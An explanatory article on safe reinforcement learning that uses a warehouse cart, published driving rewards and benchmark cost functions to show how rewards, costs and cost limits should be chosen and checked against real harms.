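# Choosing Cost and Reward Metrics for Safety Constraints in Learned Control

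## What rewards, costs and safety constraints are

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller may steer a robot, run a chemical process or recommend a dose of a drug. A training program lets it act, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which goes up when the controller does something dangerous or gets into a dangerous situation. A safety constraint requires the total cost to stay below some limit. People decide what both numbers measure, and if the cost measures harm inaccurately, a controller can satisfy the constraint and still be unsafe.

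### States, actions, policies and returns

For example, a computer may control a cart that carries pallets across a warehouse where people also work. Several times a second, the computer receives the state, a description of the cart's position and speed and the sensors' estimates of where the nearest people are. It then sends an action, which is a command to the motors and steering. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and it may give probabilities for several actions instead of choosing one.

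The reward function gives a number at every step, say 1 when the cart sets a pallet down in the right bay and 0 otherwise. The rewards of one episode (here, one shift) add up to the return. Chance affects every shift, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many shifts. Many researchers also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

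A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Safety can be put into the reward by taking some away each time the cart has a near miss. This follows the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can express any goal or purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify what has to be true of a goal for this to work. However, the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a collision carries a penalty of −100, but the best-scoring behaviour may still include collisions if colliding leads to enough reward or if the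 penalty is on the wrong scale.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard alternative keeps the two numbers apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a cost function c added to the reward function r, and a cost limit d. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

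where s and a are the state and action at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over everything chance can do while the policy runs. In words: get the highest expected return you can, among the policies whose expected total cost is at most d. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this undiscounted form, while Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, discount both sums. They also allow several cost functions, each with its own limit, which matters for machines that can be unsafe in unrelated ways. For a drone, the textbook's example, collision avoidance has to hold in every state, while a battery reserve is a matter for the whole mission.

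The vocabulary varies a good deal. *SGPC* (2026) uses "safety threshold" and "cost limit" interchangeably, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) calls the same quantity a "safety budget".

The cost function can be a binary signal that is 1 inside an unsafe set of states and actions, or a continuous function of the distance to the boundary of that set (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022, *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). An expected sum is one of several ways to turn these per-step costs into a constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations, some of which limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state or apply at every step. They describe the expected sum as one of the most popular.

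The formula uses expected cost, which does not distinguish frequent small costs from rare large ones. A cart that incurs a cost of 3 on every shift has an expected cost of 3 per shift, and so does a cart that incurs nothing on ninety-nine shifts and 300 on the hundredth.

### A worked example, and the price of cost

Suppose training could produce three policies for the cart. Return is pallets delivered per shift. Cost is the number of close passes, meaning times the cart moves within a metre of a person. The cost limit is 3.

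| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | **7** | 4 | −8 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | **5** | −1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

A breaks the limit. B and C both respect it, and B delivers more, so B is the solution. C is safer by this measure, but the CMDP does not rank policies by cost once they meet the limit.

The right-hand columns show the usual way of computing such a solution, the Lagrangian form, which ranks policies by return minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. B beats A when 8 − 3λ is greater than 10 − 6λ, which means λ above 2/3. B beats C when 8 − 3λ is greater than 2, which means λ below 2. So any λ between 2/3 and 2 selects B. These two limits are the number of extra pallets gained per extra close pass. Going from C to B adds six pallets and three close passes, or 2 pallets per pass,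 while going from B to A adds only 2/3 of a pallet per pass.

A fixed penalty in the reward is the same thing with λ chosen in advance, and the table shows the effect of a badly chosen λ. At 0.5, training picks the policy that breaks the limit, and at 3 it picks the one that hardly works. A good value also doesn't carry over from one task to the next. If the designers had given ten points per pallet instead of one, the range of λ that selects B would be 6.7 to 20. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, over five control tasks. The largest value that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two.

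Constrained methods therefore adjust λ during training. Liu and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

with J_r the expected return and J_c the expected cost. (For a given λ the extra term λd is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the ranking.) The price goes up while the cost is over the limit and comes down while it is under. Say each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ and then adds to λ a tenth of the excess cost. At λ = 0 the winner is A, whose cost is 3 over the limit, so λ moves to 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9. There B wins. Its cost is exactly at the limit and λ stays put.

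That result depends on the numbers. If the limit is raised to 4, the best policy is to drive like A on a randomly chosen third of shifts and like B on the rest, for an expected cost of 4 and a return of about 8.7. No fixed value of λ singles out this mixture. At λ = 2/3, A, B and every mixture of them all score 6, and no other value gives any reason to mix them. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, and that folding the costs into one reward may not recover it, even at the optimal multipliers. This is a real objection to the view that one reward is always enough, though the post grants that a randomised controller is hard to defend in many applications, including autonomous driving.

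With the limit at 4, the adjusting procedure just described repeats a cycle in which λ moves from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.7 and the winning policies are A, B and B. The average cost over the rounds is 4, as intended, but stopping training on a round when A wins produces a policy with a cost of 6. Real training is much more complex and oscillates too. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a technique from control engineering to damp these swings. Liu and colleagues hold that methods of this family offer little guarantee of safety, either during training or at the end of it.

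A constraint gives people a more sensible question to answer. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the fine at the start, whereas constrained reinforcement learning fixes an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it. Most people would find it easier to argue about collisions per thousand trips than about the right fine in units of reward. The designer still only picks a level of the cost, so OpenAI is too generous in describing this as picking outcomes and leaving the trade-offs to the algorithm. Whether picking a cost level amounts to picking an outcome depends on how the cost relates to injury and damage.

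### From the feared outcome to the reported metric

Papers often conflate several things when they describe rewards, costs and safety constraints. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the typical shorthand: the reward measures task performance and the cost "measures safety". Distinguishing five things helps anyone who has to choose or judge a cost.

| Term | What it is | For the warehouse cart |
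|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The harm people want to avoid | The cart injures a worker |
| Hazard | A condition of the system that can lead to that harm | The cart moves within a metre of a person |
| Cost signal | The number that training receives | 1 each time the range sensor registers a close pass |
| Cost limit | The largest total the constraint allows | 3 per shift, on average |
| Evaluation metric | What people use to judge the finished policy | Contacts with people during a month of supervised driving |

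Safety engineers have long distinguished losses from hazards. Thomas (2013), in slides on a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), defines a loss as an undesired event such as death, injury or property damage, and a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. A hazard need not end in a loss. In the *STPA Handbook*'s example of a nuclear plant, engineers control the release of radioactive material, but whether a release kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which they don't control. The handbook then states the opposite of each hazard as a safety constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a requirement that aircraft keep that separation. A cost function is a numerical version of the same step. Assigning costs to hazards instead of injuries is also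 more practical, because injuries should be so rare that one would almost never occur during training.

The cost limit's counterpart in engineering is tolerable risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It bases what is tolerable on society's current values. The CMDP formula doesn't convert tolerable risk into a value of d, so someone has to do it by hand. Suppose one close pass in 100,000 injures a person and the cart works 1,000 shifts a year. A limit of 3 close passes per shift then permits 3,000 close passes and about 0.03 injuries a year. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the cart can satisfy the same constraint and still injure someone about every three years.

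Confusing the cost signal with the cost limit leads people to fix the wrong one. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a loose cost function may fail to ensure safety during learning, while one that is too conservative may ruin the reward. The warning is sound, but their example of a conservative cost function is a bound of zero or less, which describes the limit rather than the cost signal. If the cart's sensor misses people who are crouching, lowering the limit from 3 to 1 does little to protect them, because the cart's passes by them are never added to the total cost.

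Evaluation can also miss errors in the cost signal. OpenAI compares algorithms in Safety Gym by average return, average total cost per episode and average cost over the whole of training. These measures are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but both cost measures are calculated from the signal used in training, so they cannot be used to detect that the signal is wrong.

All this bears on what a guarantee is worth. Achiam and colleagues prove that after each idealised update of their algorithm the expected discounted cost exceeds the limit by no more than

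$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ caps how far one update may move the policy, and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. The bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it comes to about 1,400 times ε. The version people run on a computer approximates the update, and when OpenAI tested it in Safety Gym, the plainer Lagrangian methods did better, against an earlier result in the field.

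Even a perfectly tight bound would apply only to the expected sum of the cost signal. It would be evidence about injuries only if the listed hazards cover the ways the cart can hurt people, the signal registers those hazards when they occur, and the limit corresponds to a rate of injury that people accept. Establishing these conditions requires knowledge of warehouses, sensors and people, which a proof about an algorithm doesn't supply.

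### Two senses of a learned safety constraint

The phrase "learned safety constraint" can mean two things. In the more common sense, people write the cost function and training produces a policy that obeys it. Liu and colleagues work in this setting. Their policy is not given the rules and learns only from signals that mark violations, but a person decided beforehand what counts as a violation. Adjusting λ changes the penalty for a close pass but not the definition of one.

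In the other sense, the cost function is an estimate that a program infers from data, such as demonstrations by experts who are assumed to respect the constraint (inverse constrained reinforcement learning) or people's judgements of which behaviour is better. In 2019, OpenAI listed combining constrained training with costs inferred from human preferences as an open problem.

A hand-written cost function is easier to check than an inferred one, because a reviewer can read it and object to the one-metre distance. An inferred cost may be a neural network with no explicit distance to read, and it can be wrong in situations the data did not cover. A policy can then stay within the limit on the inferred cost and still break the rule the experts had in mind.

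### Simulated, offline and real-world training

In simulated training, the policy acts in a computer model of the world, where it can try any action and crash any number of times. In offline learning, the policy learns without acting, from a fixed set of records of another policy's decisions, such as those of human drivers or doctors. In real-world training, the policy learns by controlling the physical machine, with people nearby.

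Learning in a simulator, from records or on a real machine puts the constraint at risk in different ways. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the constraint to hold under the true dynamics, which nobody knows exactly, but a simulator gives costs only for simulated events. Records contain real events but do not show what would have followed from an action that no one took. Training on them poses no risk to anyone, which is why Wachi and colleagues call offline learning well suited to safety, but the resulting policy may still be unsafe in use. On a real machine, a policy may perform poorly while it learns, as long as it stays safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* requires the constraint to hold in every training episode, including the first.

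Most of the evidence about constrained methods comes from simulation. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most applications of reinforcement learning were only simulations and did not take safety into account. Achiam and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated walking robots. The 2026 work on damping oscillations leaves real robots and safety-critical systems to future research.

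## Deciding what belongs in the reward and what in the constraint

For each harm that a controller might do, the designer has to decide before training starts whether to penalize it in the reward, limit it with a constraint, or leave it to a fixed rule that the policy can't override. The right choice depends mostly on what people already know about the harm, so the first step is to ask them.

### Sorting the harms

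The first step is to list the outcomes that matter, working with people who know the job. For the warehouse cart, these are the shift supervisor, the mechanic, the safety officer and some of the people who walk the aisles. The list can get long. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) names collisions, travel time, fuel, wear, breaches of the law, the passengers' experience, and effects on cyclists, pedestrians and the climate. Anything missing from both the reward and the constraints has no weight in training. For example, if the reward counts progress and comfort appears in neither, the controller isn't penalized for the discomfort of hard braking.

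The list should include harms of omission, which are caused by failing to act. They are easy to forget because accident reports usually describe something a machine did. A parked cart won't run anyone over, but it may be blocking a fire exit or delaying a delivery that a hospital is waiting for.

For each harm, ask whether people would accept more of it in return for more task success. If they would, and they know the rate of exchange, the harm can go in the reward. If they can't name a rate but can name a tolerable level, it becomes a constraint. If it must never happen, it needs a fixed rule outside the learned policy, such as a shield (a check at run time that blocks or replaces unsafe actions) or a plain mechanical switch. The cart's list might come out like this:

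| Harm | What people know about it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre wear and electricity | The price per kilometre | Reward |
| Crushed goods | Their invoice value | Reward |
| Close passes | The safety officer accepts 3 per shift | Constraint |
| Urgent orders left waiting | The customer accepts one late order a week | A constraint of its own |
| Driving on after touching a person | Nobody accepts it at all | A bumper switch that cuts the motor's power |

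A cost limit of zero can't replace the switch, because training may not meet the limit. But fixed rules need a sensor that detects the danger in time and a safe alternative action, and a sweeping rule blocks good actions too. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) makes this objection to the idea that a controller is safe if it never does anything irreversible, since some irreversible actions are the right ones.

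The same harm can sensibly appear in both the reward and the constraint. A designer who wants fewer close passes than the constraint allows can add a small penalty for each one to the reward. Double counting is a problem when it is accidental. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a driving reward penalizes both collisions and repair bills, so it counts the same damage to the car twice.

### What a penalty implies

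Suppose a car's reward is +1 for each metre driven and −100 for each crash. Each crash cancels the reward for 100 metres of driving, so any policy that averages more than 100 metres between crashes scores better than staying parked, which scores 0. For example, a car that drives 150 metres and crashes scores 50. Hardly anyone would accept this trade-off if it were stated in words, but it follows from two numbers that look reasonable.

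A designer can also use this check in reverse to set the crash penalty. If the reward is one point per metre and the designer thinks a car should stay parked unless it can average 100,000 kilometres per crash, the penalty needs to be 100 million points.

Knox and colleagues do the calculation for whole trips, which also covers rewards that don't pay by the metre. They compare a trip that arrives, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward's risk tolerance is the probability p of arriving at which driving and staying parked score the same:

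$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

where G is the total reward of a trip. Take a 10-kilometre trip and the reward above. Arriving scores 10,000, crashing halfway scores 5,000 − 100 = 4,900, and staying parked scores 0. No value of p solves the equation, because even a certain crash beats staying parked. With a penalty of 100,000, crashing halfway scores −95,000 and p comes to about 0.905. That is 9.5 completed trips for every crash, or one crash per 100 kilometres once the half trip is added, which agrees with the simple method of dividing the penalty by the reward per metre.

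To find acceptable rates of exchange, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, and they were surprised by how much of this work other people had already done. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which lets designers put a price on a small risk of death. Suppose that a delivered pallet earns $2 and that one close pass in ten million kills somebody. A close pass then costs $1.16, or 0.58 of a pallet. In the earlier example, policy A delivers ten pallets per shift with six close passes, and policy B delivers eight with three. At this price, A scores about 6.5 and B about 6.3, so A scores higher even though it makes twice as many close passes as the safety officer allows. Including nonfatal injuries could raise the price above two-thirds of a pallet, at which point B would score higher. Because the price and the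 limit came from different people, they may not agree, and it is better to check this before training.

### How published driving rewards fared

Knox and colleagues applied such checks to research on autonomous driving. They collected 19 publications, studied 10 in detail, and could calculate the relevant totals for 9. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. The other two ranked these correctly but still allowed a lot of risk. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does.

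The drunk teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate for young drivers by 37, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which the authors say should not be held to real-world standards. Still, a factor of 2,000 leaves room for much error. The authors also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would probably make the results worse, because the crash penalty comes after the reward for distance travelled and is therefore discounted more.

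These results describe the rewards and don't show that the trained cars crashed. In the 10-kilometre example, arriving safely scores far more than crashing, and a good driver would earn that higher score. The flaw matters when the car can't arrive safely, as in a snowstorm that would keep a sensible human driver at home.

Eight of the ten research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at its driving, changed the weights and trained again. A penalty chosen this way reflects whatever got one algorithm to drive acceptably in one simulator, and it may have been set without anyone deciding how bad a crash is.

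One practical argument for low penalties is that a policy crashes constantly early in training, so a realistic penalty may teach it that not moving is best. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and propose starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The Lagrangian method also raises its penalty during training, but it stops when the policy meets the cost limit, whereas Knox and colleagues stop at a value that people derived from acceptable risk.

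Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded or penalised driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, even though the outcome of the drive was what mattered. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Treating lane changes as a cost in a constraint would create the same problem. Knox and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes and keeping any hints about good behaviour in a separate term, using methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged.

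Their full set has eight checks. Besides the ones above, they look for loopholes that a trained policy has found (such as driving in circles to collect the reward for progress), missing or duplicated items, and papers that don't fully state the problem. Only one of the ten papers gave its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode in full. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but objected that people can't carry out some of the checks by hand. To check whether a reward encourages bad behaviour anywhere in city traffic, a person would have to imagine every situation that could arise there. The review suggests that programs which generate dangerous traffic scenarios could do part of this work. The objection is fair for loopholes, but it applies much less to the comparison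 with a parked car, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### The argument for keeping reward and cost separate

Ray and colleagues, who introduced Safety Gym, want to keep safety requirements separate from the task reward. As in the *STPA Handbook*, they treat a safety requirement as a constraint that keeps a system away from hazards, and they see two problems with using a penalty instead. A designer can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. And a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't keep the controller safe while it learns.

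The exchange-rate check needs no training, but it only partly solves the first problem. It shows which trades a reward would accept, but how often the trained policy does harm also depends on which trades the surroundings offer. With a penalty of one pallet per close pass, the cart in the earlier example settles on policy B, which makes three close passes per shift. Suppose the cart moves to a busier hall, where a fast policy delivers 20 pallets with eight close passes and a careful one delivers 14 with three. Under the same penalty, the fast policy scores 12 and the careful one 11, so the cart makes eight close passes per shift. A cost limit of three would have selected the careful policy in the new hall and B in the old one. The limit caps the harm in both halls, but the number of pallets given up to avoid each close pass then varies with the hall. If the safety officer knows how many close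 passes are acceptable, such as three per shift, it is better to put that number in the constraint.

Ray and colleagues write that choosing constraints, and getting the controller to respect them while it explores, resolves both problems. For the second problem, this claims more than a constraint can achieve by itself, because most of the work is in getting the controller to respect it during exploration. A Lagrangian method whose multiplier starts at zero will break the limit in its early rounds, as the cart did.

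Ray and colleagues respond better to a more basic criticism, that people can get a cost function wrong just as they can a reward, so constraints only move the problem. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that separating instructions into "do"s and "don't"s should make the "don't"s easier to learn and reuse. For example, "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little help with another. They call this a conjecture, and it seems right about the rule but less so about numerical limits. One metre of clearance may suit a cart, but it would stop a robot arm from ever handing anyone a tool.

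### The argument for a single reward

The opposing view is that a single reward is enough if its penalty is set correctly. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that constrained methods often break their constraints anyway, partly because people set the limit too high. They therefore keep a single reward and ask how large the penalty for an unsafe ending must be for the best policy to make such endings as unlikely as possible, whatever the task rewards are.

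In a small example from the paper, a controller loses 1 point per step until it reaches an end state. The goal is two steps away, and an unsafe end state is one step away. If the penalty for ending unsafely is only 1 point, the best policy goes straight to the unsafe state because that loses the fewest points. Once the penalty exceeds 2 points, the best policy goes to the goal. The penalty has to exceed whatever the controller could save by ending unsafely.

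In general, two properties of the environment determine how much that is. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that do eventually end it. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy matters. For any two policies, find the state from which their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It equals 1 when nothing is left to chance and falls towards 0 as chance takes over. With task rewards between R_min and R_max, the "Minmax penalty" is

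$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

For example, if rewards range from −0.1 to 1, the diameter is 50 steps and the controllability is 1, the penalty is (−0.1 − 1) × 50 / 1 = −55. If randomness halves the controllability, the penalty doubles to −110.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any penalty more severe than this, the best policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending. They also state that with any milder penalty the best policy is unsafe, but this does not hold in general. If the safe route is also the quickest and earns the most reward, a much milder penalty is enough. The first result is the useful one for a designer, because it gives a penalty that is large enough even in the worst case.

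Calculating D and C exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so in practice the controller estimates the penalty as it learns. A state's value is the total reward the controller expects from there on, and the estimate is the gap between the highest and lowest values it has predicted for any state. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule, which works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The estimate leaves out C, so the proof for the exact penalty doesn't apply to it. The 2023 paper relies on the penalty growing each time the controller enters an unsafe state.

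Experiments on a harder version of a Safety Gym task, where touching a hazard ended the episode, compared the learned penalty with one unconstrained algorithm and two constrained ones, over ten runs each. The constrained algorithms had a cost limit of zero, the best setting found for them. All three alternatives earned high returns but hit hazards at a fairly high rate. The learned penalty led to far fewer failures but a lower return. This is good evidence that setting a cost limit of zero doesn't guarantee zero failures in practice, which is the reason to use a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

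This result is weaker evidence against constraints in general, because the paper altered the task so that every violation was final, the only case its theory covers. The paper says its method can't yet handle unsafe states from which the controller can continue, or harms of different severity, such as breaking a vase and hitting a baby. The warehouse cart can continue after a close pass, and the safety officer accepts three of them.

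### What each approach requires

The Minmax penalty and a constraint have partly different aims. The penalty is so large that no amount of task reward can make up for a higher chance of an unsafe ending, so the method aims for the lowest achievable risk, whereas a constraint aims for a tolerable one. Suppose every trip by the cart carries some small risk of injury, and a cart that shuts itself down at the dock counts as having ended safely. The policy with the lowest risk is to shut down at once, but under a constraint that tolerates a little risk, the cart would work. The question of whether to start at all comes up all the time in a warehouse or a hospital. It hardly comes up in *ROSARL*, because the robot in the experiments had a goal to reach and the theory assumes that putting off the end forever is always worse than finishing.

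| Approach | What people must know beforehand | What they learn only from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the reward | How much task success one unit of harm is worth | How often the harm occurs |
| Constraint | How to measure the hazard, and what level is tolerable | How much task success the limit costs |
| Minmax penalty | Which endings are unsafe, and that none is worth any gain | The remaining risk, and how much of the task gets done |
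| Fixed rule | Which actions to block, how to detect the danger in time, and what to do instead | How often the rule interrupts the work |

Nangue Tasse and colleagues are right that their method requires the least from the designer, who only marks the unsafe states and leaves the controller to learn the rest. But the critics' point about badly written cost functions also applies to the list of unsafe states.

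If people would accept a harm in exchange for a known amount of benefit, it is simplest to put the harm in the reward, and there is little reason to add a constraint. Ray and colleagues' argument for a constraint is stronger when the harm has an accepted level. The Minmax penalty suits a harm that ends the episode and that nobody would accept for any benefit, though even then it works best alongside a fixed rule such as a shield. Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider the two compatible because a shield changes what the controller's actions do and leaves the reward unchanged.

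### The benefit has to be in the reward

A constraint pushes a policy to do less of whatever raises the cost, and only the reward or another constraint pushes back. If risky actions have a benefit that the reward doesn't measure, training will reduce that benefit without penalty, and none of the reported metrics will show the reduction.

Suppose the cart's urgent orders all arrive at a crowded loading bay. Policy B delivers six ordinary pallets and two urgent ones per shift, with three close passes. Policy E avoids the bay and delivers eight ordinary pallets, with one close pass. If every pallet earns 1 point, both policies score 8. Both also meet a cost limit of 3, so the training objective doesn't favor either. If the safety officer tightens the limit to 2, only E meets it, and training selects E. This looks like a pure improvement because the return is still 8 and the cost is lower, but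 E leaves the urgent orders at the bay.

If an urgent pallet now earns 3 points, B scores 12 and E scores 8, so at a limit of 3 the cart follows B. At a limit of 2, its best option is to follow B on half of its shifts and E on the other half, for an average of 10. The loss from the tighter limit now appears in the score as 2 points per shift, and people can debate whether the extra safety is worth it. In medicine, the forgotten benefit may be the treatment itself. For example, a cost on high doses can lead a policy to withhold a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, from a patient who needs it.

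A reward can include the benefit and still measure it badly. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a self-driving car for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway would get the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though they would much prefer the taxi that cancels.

When nobody can say how many reward points the benefit is worth, the designer can protect it with a second constraint. This constraint uses a cost that rises by 1 for each urgent order left waiting, with a limit of one a week in this example. The two limits are incompatible if no policy can serve the crowded bay and keep its distance from the people there. In that case, the supervisor has to change something other than the policy, for instance by moving the urgent orders to a quieter door.

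## Cost functions for simulated robots and for physical machines

A designer who limits a harm with a constraint needs a cost function that goes up when the harm gets close. Many researchers take theirs from free software packages of simulated robots. These packages show clearly how a cost function works, but their numbers rarely suit a machine that works near people.

### Safety Gym and its successors

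Safety Gym puts a simulated robot in a cluttered arena and gives it a task, such as driving to a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box. Costs can come from five kinds of object. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should stay out of, vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles and gremlins are moving obstacles. The fifth kind is the wrong buttons in the button task, which the robot should not press. By default, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot interacts unsafely with any of these objects and 0 otherwise.

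The software reports a separate cost for each kind of object, but Ray and colleagues merged these costs in their experiments. Each step in those experiments has a cost of 1 whether the robot enters a circle, hits a gremlin or does both. The designer also decides which objects incur a cost. In one of the standard arenas, a vase stands among the hazards, but hitting it adds no cost.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, keeps most of these objects and adds speed limits for walking robots, walls that a robot shouldn't cross, and a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. One finger joint can turn 20 degrees either way, but every step it spends beyond 10 degrees incurs a cost of 1. Engineers similarly protect real machines by keeping them well inside their mechanical range.

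*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent package. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a GPU. It also comes with a published formula for every cost, which makes it a convenient catalogue of cost functions.

### Binary costs and hinge costs

CRAX offers two versions of its speed constraint:

$$c_t = w\,\mathbf{1}[v_t > \tau] \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_t = w\,\max(0,\; v_t - \tau)$$

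Here v is the robot's speed at step t, τ is the speed limit and w is a weight. The first version is binary, so the cost is w above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The second is a hinge, which stays at 0 up to the speed limit and then grows with the excess.

For the four-legged "Ant" robot, the easiest speed limit is 2.62 metres per second. With w = 1, steps at 2.63 m/s and 5 m/s both have a binary cost of 1, but their hinge costs are 0.01 and 2.38. The binary cost gives no incentive to slow from 5 m/s to 4, because it stays at 1 until the speed drops below 2.62. The hinge cost falls with every reduction in speed towards the limit, which usually helps training.

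The other costs in CRAX use the same two shapes, apart from one that grows with the square of the intrusion:

| What the robot should avoid | Shape | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Touching a solid obstacle | Binary | A fixed amount for each obstacle |
| Entering a round hazard zone | Hinge | Weight × max(0, 1 − d/r), with d the distance to the centre and r the radius |
| Exceeding a speed limit | Binary by default | A fixed amount |
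| Rising above a height limit | Hinge | Weight × the excess height, divided by a scale |
| Putting a restricted foot on the floor | Binary | A fixed amount for each foot |
| Leaving the permitted area | Binary | A fixed amount |
| Stepping into a zone on a path | Quadratic | Weight × max(0, 1 − d/r)², plus a cost for falling |

When a foot is halfway into a round zone, the hinge cost is half the weight and the quadratic cost is a quarter of it. The quadratic therefore gives a smaller penalty for grazing the edge, and choosing between them means judging how much worse a deep intrusion is than a shallow one.

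A hinge also lets many small violations cost as much as a few large ones. At w = 1, a hundred steps at 0.1 m/s over the speed limit have a total cost of 10, the same as four steps at 2.5 m/s over. If the danger comes from high speeds, these two cases should not have equal cost, and the designer needs a curve that steepens as speed rises or a separate cost for high speeds.

Even in a simulator, the measured quantity can differ from the danger it stands for. The height constraint in CRAX represents a low ceiling by limiting the height of the robot's centre of mass. A humanoid robot could crouch far enough to satisfy it and still raise an arm into the ceiling. The software could check every part of the body, so measuring only the centre of mass is a choice made for convenience. This does no harm in a benchmark because there is no actual ceiling.

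### What a cost limit of 25 allows

The Safety Gym software doesn't set a cost limit. Ray and colleagues leave that to the system's designer, but used a limit of 25 per episode in their own experiments. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so a robot that meets the limit exactly spends 2.5% of its steps doing something unsafe. Ji and colleagues kept the limit of 25, and so did Tomilin and colleagues, whose episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps.

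The same limit therefore permits very different amounts of danger. The table below assumes a cost of exactly 1 per unsafe step, which may not hold for every CRAX task because the weights vary and some costs are hinge functions.

| CRAX task | Steps per episode | Simulated time | Share of steps that may be unsafe | The same share of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a robot arm | 200 | 4 s | 12.5% | 7.5 minutes |
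| Walking with some feet raised | 500 | 25 s | 5% | 3 minutes |
| Circling inside a boundary | 1,000 | 8 s | 2.5% | 1.5 minutes |
| Walking under a speed limit (humanoid) | 2,000 | 30 s | 1.25% | 45 seconds |

Few people would accept a factory arm that spent seven and a half minutes of every hour inside a forbidden zone. The limit is also an average over episodes, so some episodes may far exceed it.

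Converting steps to seconds is useful when adapting a benchmark cost, because the total depends on how often the controller acts. If engineers double the control rate and leave the cost function unchanged, one second in a danger zone adds twice as much cost as before. To keep the constraint equally strict, they then have to double the cost limit or halve the cost per step.

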